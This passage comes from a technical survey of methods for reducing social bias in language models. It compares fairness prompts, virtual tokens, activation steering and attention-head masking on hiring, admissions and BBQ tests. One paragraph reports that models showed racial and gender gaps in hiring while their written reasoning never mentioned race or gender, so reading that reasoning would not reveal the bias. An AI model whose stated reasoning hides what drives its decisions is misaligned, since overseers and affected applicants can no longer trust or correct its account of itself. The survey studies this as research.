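| Plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Reversed stereotypes | 18.1 | −0.62 | −0.80 | −0.56 | 0.87 |

No strategy consistently broke the link between original and remaining bias across models. But breaking it is a questionable goal, since the amount of bias that remains matters more to a user than its resemblance to the original. A correlation of −0.80 means that the model now tends to have the opposite bias about each occupation. The placeholders substantially reduced the average bias of the other three models while leaving the correlation high.

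The experiments did not test whether virtual tokens trained to reduce the bias would do better than these prompts.

### Fairness instructions in admissions and hiring

An instruction can also make a model stop distinguishing between applicants at all. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B made-up university and job applications. Each listed qualifications, such as grades or years of experience, and a name suggesting the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

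The bias score measures how much decisions on identical qualifications vary across the four kinds of name. It is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions, multiplied by 100 and averaged over all applications. A score of 0 means that the name's apparent race never changes the decision. The maximum, 50, means that the model accepts two of the groups and rejects the other two for every application.

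The table gives the score for university admissions, followed by the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

| Added instruction | Gemma 2B | LLaMA 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 / 0 | 14.2 / 0 |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 / −25 | 0.9 / +47 |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 / −13 | 0.1 / +48 |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 / −55 | 16.5 / +28 |
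| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.5 / −52 | 0 / +48 |

Gemma originally accepted 55% of applicants, but the instruction about affirmative action made it reject everyone. Three of the instructions made LLaMA accept practically everyone. Bias scores were low in these cases because the models made the same decision for nearly every applicant. Two instructions made Gemma both stricter and more biased.

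These models are very small, and the prompt already told Gemma to be very selective, so the collapse may not carry over to better models. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of it with Llama 3.1 8B on BBQ, which mixes questions that lack enough information with ones that have a clear answer. Asking the model to check itself for bias raised its accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 87.7% but lowered it on the clear ones from 91.2% to 73.0%. Their method, which fixes the values of neurons linked to bias, reached 74.5% on the ambiguous questions and 89.0% on the clear ones. The two approaches have similar average accuracy, 80.4% for the instruction and 81.7% for their method, but the instruction made the model much more likely to miss answers that were in the text.

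On larger models, the main problem is that instructions stop working when the context changes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four fairness instructions on hiring decisions. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. Adding a real company's description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, brought back differences of up to 12% in interview rates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models at the time, had racial gaps of 6–9% with one company's description.

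The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates and persisted when the researchers removed the passages about diversity from the description. In the biased cases the researchers examined, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

Virtual tokens trained for fairness would need the same test, with added company details and stricter selection. The neutral rewordings that Gavrikov and colleagues tried were a much easier test.

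### Editing the representation of race

Activation steering can target a group difference more directly than an instruction can. Suppose that along one direction in a model's activations, applicants with White names average 3 and those with Black names average 1. Subtracting 1 from everyone leaves 2 and 0, so the difference is unchanged. Karvonen and Marks instead move every applicant to the midpoint, 2. If *v* is an activation vector, *u* the direction with length 1 and *b* the midpoint, the edited vector is

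$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u\rangle - b\right)u.$$

This removes the difference along *u* and leaves all perpendicular directions alone, so it need not shrink relevant differences as a virtual token can.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender by comparing average activations in a separate synthetic dataset, then applied the edit at every layer and position of four open models with 12 to 27 billion weights. After the edit, gaps on real résumés were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also worked when a college affiliation, rather than a name, suggested the candidate's race. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The résumés aren't labeled with correct hiring decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether the edited models chose better candidates.

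Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different edit. They searched Gemma's activations for a subspace, or set of directions, whose contents they could copy from one applicant's run into another's to get the decision the model would have made if the second applicant had the first one's name. The best subspace for admissions did this 85% of the time, but it had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it may well have encoded more than race.

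They then replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over a batch of applicants. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions, where its acceptance rate rose by 5 points, and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. LLaMA's score in admissions fell from 14.2 to 9.6, but White applicants moved from last place to first. The edit made LLaMA's bias worse in hiring, where its acceptance rate fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants. Editing a subspace that researchers identify with race can therefore still produce a large racial gap.

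The edit only partly carried over to new settings. Gemma's subspace from admissions also worked in hiring, where it lowered the score from 7.3 to 2.7. When the researchers presented the same admissions data as a bulleted list, the edit cut acceptance from 41% to about 4%. When the application stated the applicant's race, the edit lowered the score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the layer's entire representation did about as well. None of LLaMA's edits transferred usefully.

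Karvonen and Marks used larger models, edited every layer and changed only one direction per attribute. Any of these differences could explain their better results. Anyone using such an edit should test it again after changing the prompt format.

### FairSteer: adding a vector when a classifier detects bias

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed vector to the model's activations only when a linear classifier predicts a biased answer. The classifier uses the activations at the last position of the input, in one middle layer. If it estimates that an unbiased answer is less than 50% likely, *FairSteer* adds the vector before the remaining layers run.

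The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the biased and unbiased prompts in 110 pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one has a biased answer and the other an unbiased one. The paper is inconsistent about the order of subtraction, but the vector has to point from biased to unbiased. Training the classifier took far more data, about 69,000 examples including those set aside for validation.

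On BBQ, FairSteer raised the accuracy of all six models tested. Llama 3 8B went from 71.0% to 90.2%, and its bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 13.6 to 1.5. Adding the steering vector every time lowered its accuracy to 62.2%, so most of the benefit depends on the classifier.

These gains are probably inflated, because the classifier's training data included as many BBQ examples as the whole test contains. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, but this is weak evidence that the method has no side effects elsewhere, because the training data also included MMLU questions and the classifier may have learned not to intervene on that test.

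UNQOVER, another set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, gives a fairer comparison. FairSteer again improved every model. CAL, a prompting method that tells the model about bias patterns or gives it counterexamples, did better than FairSteer on four of the six models when the prompt contained no examples, but FairSteer did better on four when the prompt included them.

The researchers also had the models continue 400 prompts about social groups, and GPT-4 rated the text for stereotypes on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 20.3 to 14.2 for Vicuna 13B but only from 19.4 to 19.2 for Llama 3 8B. Measured toxicity rose slightly in two models. Free text therefore improved much less reliably than multiple-choice answers.

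Other steering studies also report gains. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) learned vectors from multiple-choice questions and tested them on short free-form answers in ten social-bias tasks, where correctness rose by an average of 6.2 points. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) reports that steering vectors reduced bias more than prompting or fine-tuning did and transferred to other tasks and models.

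### Masking attention heads

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, switch off part of the model instead of adding to it. They asked models to choose between groups, for example to say whether men or women are more trustworthy. Across eight models, an average of 52% of answers were unfair when the models were told to answer directly, and 9% when they were told to reason step by step.

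DiffHeads scores how strongly each attention head pushes the model towards its answer. It then zeroes the output of heads that rank highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones. The table gives the percentage of unfair answers.

| Model and conversation | Direct answer | Direct answer, heads masked | Step-by-step answer, no masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one turn | 57.9 | 28.5 | 22.1 |
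| Qwen 2.5 7B, one turn | 31.7 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two turns | 47.5 | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two turns | 83.1 | 53.6 | 5.9 |

Masking random heads did not have the same effect and sometimes made the answers worse. But in three of the four cases, asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better than masking. Asking for reasoning is not a general solution, though. Karvonen and Marks found that it removed a hiring gap, but the gap returned when they made the selection stricter.

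Masking also damaged other abilities. Llama lost 6.7 points on a knowledge test and 4.2 on school mathematics, and Qwen lost 2.3 and 1.8 on the same tests. Han and colleagues call the impact minimal, which is hard to accept for Llama. Their measure of fairness is also narrow, because the language model used as a judge counts a refusal to choose as fair.

In a smaller test of the same idea, Sivakumar and colleagues replaced the outputs of Mistral 7B's ten most biased heads with their averages. The model's average selection bias fell only from 34% to 27%.

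### Practical differences

Removing any of these interventions restores the original model, but they differ in what a user needs to set them up. The storage figures below assume a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers.

| | Written instruction | Virtual tokens | Activation steering | Head masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text input | Input embeddings, and normally gradients for training | Activations inside the model | Output of individual heads |
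| Labelled data | None, except for testing | About 450 to 269,000 comments in the toxicity studies | 110 pairs and about 69,000 other examples for FairSteer | 100 automatically judged answers in one test |
| Numbers stored | None | 40,960 for ten tokens | 8,193 for FairSteer's vector and classifier | A list of heads |
| Running cost | Longer input, and longer replies if the model reasons | Longer input | A small calculation in one or more layers | 0.81 seconds per reply instead of 0.62 in one test |
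| Legibility | Readable, but with unpredictable effects | Mostly unreadable | A named direction, which may contain more than its name suggests | Identifiable heads with uncertain functions |
| Evidence on free text | Fewer unfair answers with step-by-step reasoning | Fewer gendered words in Arif and colleagues' experiment | Small to moderate gains with FairSteer | Fewer unfair answers to questions about two groups |

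For a user with full access to a model, there is better evidence on recent hiring decisions for editing an activation direction than for using virtual tokens. Finding the direction requires only average activations. The advantage of virtual tokens is that training can target a particular gap and use the true labels, which matters for equalised odds. A direct comparison would use the same model and data for both methods and measure each group's error rates.

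Steering is not generally better than writing a prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than the best prompting method without causing more side effects overall. However, they mainly tested whether a method could make a chosen concept appear in the reply, and treated social bias as one of the side effects. It may be easier for a model to follow an instruction to mention a topic than one to ignore a name.

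None of the main studies above reports a deployed system that uses virtual tokens for fairness. Karvonen and Marks note that LinkedIn and Indeed have deployed language-model tools for recruitment, but give no example that uses virtual tokens. A company that can only send text to a hosted model could not insert such tokens or edit activations, so of these four methods it could use only written instructions.
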